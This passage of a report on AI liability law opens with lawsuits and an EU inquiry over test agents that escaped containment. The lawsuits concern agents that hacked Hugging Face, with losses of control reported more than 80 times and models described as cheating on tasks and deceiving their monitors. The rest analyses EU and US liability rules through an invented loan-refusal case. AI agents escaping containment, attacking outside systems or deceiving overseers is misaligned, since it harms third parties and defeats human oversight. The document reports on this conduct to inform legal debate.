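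All three proposals also leave courts to decide who the principal is. In the British test, the Institute ran the exercise and gave Mythos 5 internet access, but Anthropic had trained the model. A rule that held only the organisation running the test responsible would give the developer too little reason to correct the model.

### Lawsuits and a bill

By early December the lawsuits over these incidents appeared to concern only OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued the company in California on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI staff caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". It points to the company's decisions to disable safeguards and to give its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It wants a court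 order against further unauthorised access.

LASST also invokes AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted by themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the state's hacking law requires. Because OpenAI's agents hacked a different organisation, LASST must also show that it suffered a loss of its own. It argues it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

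California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither accusation requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

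The complaint describes the models as agents that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the people monitoring them, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. As in the Lines complaint, this description of the AI supports the case against the company, because the worse the models' known behaviour, the less excuse OpenAI had for testing them without adequate containment. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

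OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it weakens any claim that no one could have foreseen the danger. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published an independent report.

California wants fines of $2,500 per violation and the profits OpenAI made through the practices. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

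Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Delangue calls the incident the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. The Next Web says this description is contested but makes the demand coherent. So Hugging Face is using the AI's autonomy to support a demand for money from the company that ran it. There is no public sign that OpenAI has paid, or that Anthropic, Meta or Google has compensated the organisations their models entered.

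### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

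Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these tests. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were doing research in what they thought were closed environments, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

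The companies' reading fits the idea of a planned real-world test better, since none of them had planned to involve outsiders. But it would exempt a company for failing to notice that its test was affecting real organisations. The Commission has a stronger argument where the model later went on sale, because a company that must assess a product's risks can hardly leave out what the product did in testing.

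## Laws written for AI and ordinary liability

The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are about developers. But people who lose out because of an AI system usually deal with the bank, employer or hospital that uses it, and may never learn who built it. Laws written for AI could give these deployers new duties. They could instead direct attention and lawsuits towards developers, and leave deployers with only the duties they already had.

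An invented case shows what difference each law would make. In spring 2028 a bank in the European Union starts using a newly released model, bought from a software company, to decide who gets a personal loan. The model treats any gap of more than six months in a person's employment as a sign that they won't repay. Sofia took a year off work after having a baby. She applies to borrow €20,000 over five years at 6 per cent interest, and the model refuses her. Another lender charges her 11 per cent, which costs her about €2,900 more. Women take more long breaks than men, so the model wrongly refuses far more women. The bank would have noticed this if it had compared its refusal rates for women and men.

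### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works much like safety rules for machinery. Companies must meet its requirements before anyone gets hurt, and public authorities enforce them. The most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and divides the duties as follows:

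| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test the system on relevant, representative data | Make sure that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the training, authority and support to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Stop using the system if it is dangerous, and tell the provider and the authorities |

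The bank must also tell Sofia that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about her and, if she asks, explain the system's role in the refusal. Before using a credit-scoring system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A bank that did this properly would probably have compared results for men and women.

These duties are new for deployers, and the oversight duty works against moral crumple zones. Under the Act, a hospital that left one nurse to check a triage program's rankings of forty patients would be failing to give that nurse enough support, so the nurse's mistake could be evidence against the hospital.

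A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. So a bank that set up a general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers could not leave those duties to the company that trained the chatbot.

The Act gives Sofia no right to compensation, though she can complain to a regulator. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the money goes to the state. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that the Commission later withdrew, acknowledged that safety requirements "do not provide for compensation of the injured person".

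### Later dates and a military exclusion

Most of these duties do not apply to deployers yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk duties that would have applied from August 2026, including those for credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to publish detailed guidance on how providers can comply. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bank could keep an old model for years without taking on the new duties.

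Deployers must already take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning their staff should understand the systems they work with. The amendments also broadened the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That makes it harder for companies to argue that privacy law kept them from checking a model for bias.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use a system like Maven without meeting the Act's requirements on logs, oversight or training. The official reasons are that each member state is responsible for its own national security and that international law is the better framework for military AI. But the laws of war require "feasible" precautions without specifying who must supervise the software or how long to keep its records. As a result,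 people who could be killed by a military deployer's mistake get none of the protection that the Act gives to loan applicants.

### Liability without fault, mostly for makers

The new Product Liability Directive does provide compensation, and victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It was originally set to cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction made this date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 law.

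The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets several kinds of help:

- A victim who shows that the claim is plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
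- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Leaving out logs that the law requires can count as breaking such a rule.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the victim only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. A victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

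The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This would help the family of the man who died after the triage program ranked him last. They could sue the developer, obtain its test results and ask the court to presume the rest of their case. The directive would not help them against the hospital, because a company that merely uses a product is not on its list of liable parties. The list follows the supply chain, starting with the manufacturer and including component makers and importers. Distributors are liable only if they fail to identify anyone further up the chain. A company that uses a product counts as its manufacturer if it also sells the product under its own name or develops it for its own use, so a hospital that had built its own triage program could be liable without fault.

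The family would therefore have an easier case against the developer than against the hospital, even if the hospital's staffing had contributed more to the death. The hospital's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the developer owed them. This is good for the family, who need only one defendant able to pay, but less good for the hospital's next patients unless the developer or its insurer then recovers part of the money from the hospital under national law.

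According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe just by printing warnings, and must allow for foreseeable misuse, including a machine operator's "lack of concentration". A carmaker in Tesla's position would find it harder to argue that a distracted driver was entirely to blame. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This is much harder than showing that its own engineers were surprised. Member states may keep or introduce exceptions to this defence, and Finland excludes it entirely.

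The preamble says that information is not a product, so a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice might argue that the advice was information and that the software worked properly. The victim would answer that software designed to give health advice is unsafe if its advice is dangerous.

### Losses that don't count

Sofia would get nothing from the directive. It compensates people for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for any professional purpose. It covers the financial consequences of these harms, such as lost income after an injury, but purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Sofia might have a claim if the refusal had made her clinically depressed, but she would still have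 to show that the model was unsafe in the directive's sense, and a credit model can be inaccurate without being unsafe.

Many of the decisions that organisations hand to AI carry this kind of risk, since a wrong answer deprives someone of a loan, a job or a benefit. Air Canada's chatbot cost Moffatt only money, and many of the false Robodebt notices also cost their recipients only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), on AI agents that carry out transactions, reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves an agent's losses with the customer and that the directive covers injuries to people but not lost money. Businesses also cannot claim under the directive, so it would not have helped the companies whose systems AI models broke into during tests.

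Protection may also start at different times in different countries. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had completed the necessary national laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five that had made no publicly known progress. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

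The Commission meant the AI Liability Directive to cover the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims against developers and deployers, for any type of loss that national law recognises. The Commission's reason was that victims must usually prove both that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss, which can be extremely difficult when an opaque AI system comes between the two.

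The proposal would have kept liability based on fault and left the burden of proof on the person suing, but it would have helped that person in two ways. First, Sofia could have asked the bank for evidence about its high-risk system and, if the bank refused, asked a court to order disclosure even before she sued. Second, if the bank disobeyed such an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty the evidence concerned.

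The other form of help was a presumption of causation. Suppose Sofia proved that the bank had failed to monitor the model as its instructions required, that this failure had probably influenced the model's output, and that the refusal had cost her €2,900. The court would then have presumed that the failure caused the refusal. The bank could have rebutted this, for example by showing that her income was too low for the loan anyway.

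The proposal had a large gap, however. Its preamble excluded harm caused by "a human assessment" when the AI "only provided information or advice". If a loan officer had considered Sofia's score and then refused her, the proposal would not have helped her. The Commission reasoned that tracing the harm in such a case is no harder than in one without AI. That may be true if the officer understood the score and could have ignored it. But an officer who can't see why the score is low can't explain it in court. The exclusion would also have given deployers a reason to put a person between the model and the customer, even if that person couldn't catch a mistake.

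The Court of Justice of the EU took a better approach in a 2023 data protection case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The test is how much influence the software has, so adding an employee to approve its results doesn't automatically change the outcome.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation in Paris, but the proposal's prospects had already looked poor, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). In May the European Parliament's internal market committee also rejected it by 32 votes to 15, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reported. The Commission formally withdrew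 it on 6 October.

IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 partly to prevent fragmentation, warning that companies and victims would otherwise face 27 different liability regimes. Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal left each country's definition of fault unchanged and allowed more generous national rules. But withdrawing it left those 27 regimes in place without even common rules on evidence.

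### What older law offers Sofia

Without the directive, Sofia depends on laws that mostly predate modern AI. She could argue that the bank was negligent because a careful lender would have compared its refusal rates. The outcome would depend on where she lives. French law allows compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law restricts it. German courts can award compensation for such losses if the defendant broke a law designed to protect people like the claimant, so the AI Act might help her indirectly. It is not settled whether the Act's duties for deployers count as that kind of law.

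Discrimination law gives Sofia a better claim. A 2004 EU directive bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, including loans. A rule that applies to everyone can break this ban if it puts women at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must show that it had a legitimate aim and that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The bank couldn't meet that test just by saying that it doesn't know how the model works. The claim is also against the deployer, because the bank refused her the loan.

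She still needs those first facts, and the refusal rates are in the bank's records. Discrimination law would not help her if the fault had nothing to do with her sex, for instance if the model had confused her with a man who had defaulted. In that case she could use data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to compensation for violations.

Few people will sue a bank over €2,900. Like the Robodebt claimants, Sofia would probably need a group action, which is easier to organise once someone discovers that the same fault affected many people.

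### American laws for the largest developers

The main state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) would not affect Sofia's bank if it were in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November that it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Both states' attorneys general can seek fines, but neither law gives victims a new right to sue for their injuries.

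These laws address disasters that few deployers could prevent, and they don't reduce a deployer's existing duties. They may help deployers and victims, who can use a developer's failure to follow its published safety plan as evidence of negligence. But the laws can make AI look like a problem for a handful of laboratories, when most harmful decisions about loans or benefits are far from catastrophic.

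Two bills in Congress would change liability more directly, in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors made when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model and its design instructions, and document its known failures. A developer that behaved recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection.

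The argument for this bill is that professionals who know a tool's limits should answer for how they use it. That works when the documentation lets a doctor recognise the tool's mistake. But a doctor who reads that a program misses 2 per cent of heart attacks still doesn't know which patients those are. The bill would then leave the hospital, or a doctor who could not have caught the error, as the only defendant, even though the developer might have been able to fix it.

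The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Unlike the European directive, it counts financial injury as harm. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. A bank that bought a faulty model and never checked the results would probably not be liable under the Act, though other laws would still apply to it. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

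The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is about fifty years old, is one of the most useful American laws for someone like Sofia. It entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. A lender whose software is too opaque to supply those reasons is still legally required to give them, and cannot pass that responsibility to the developer. If Sofia's bank had to write "gap in employment" in its letter, she would at least know what to challenge.

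### Is neutral law enough?

The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "big reluctance" among national governments and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari called the AI Act a full rulebook and accused those "screaming for more regulation" of living on another planet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

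People who think ordinary liability law is enough can point to Moffatt, who beat Air Canada without a lawyer by using a general rule about careless statements. Such rules apply to whatever technology comes next, and they keep the focus on what the deployer did. A special law for AI can lead to disputes about whether a system counts as AI, and companies may treat compliance with it as proof that they were careful. Its presumptions could also make a blameless company pay if it cannot reconstruct what its software did.

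Kokalari's argument is weaker than this general case, because most of the AI Act's duties for deployers won't apply for another year. Even when they do, fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares's publication. Benifei also thinks the withdrawal left victims struggling to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes decisions on its own.

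The Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers liable for AI that injures people or damages their homes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who supports new rules, therefore chose a poor example when she told the Parliament that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Her call for a law that covers testing and development is more persuasive, because a manufacturer can escape liability under the directive by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

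Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove, because nobody had to examine how the software worked. Sofia has only the bank's refusal, and she can't know whether the bank was careless until she sees how the model treated other people. The general rules on fault are good enough for her case, but she can't use them without evidence that the bank controls.

Lawmakers could fix this without making every deployer liable for every AI error. They could revive the withdrawn proposal's rules on disclosure, extend them to cases where an employee approved the AI's recommendation, and leave national courts to decide what counts as fault. Banks would object to the cost and to revealing trade secrets, but the proposal limited disclosure to necessary evidence in plausible claims and let courts protect confidential information. A bank that had compared its refusal rates before using the model would only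 have to hand over the results.
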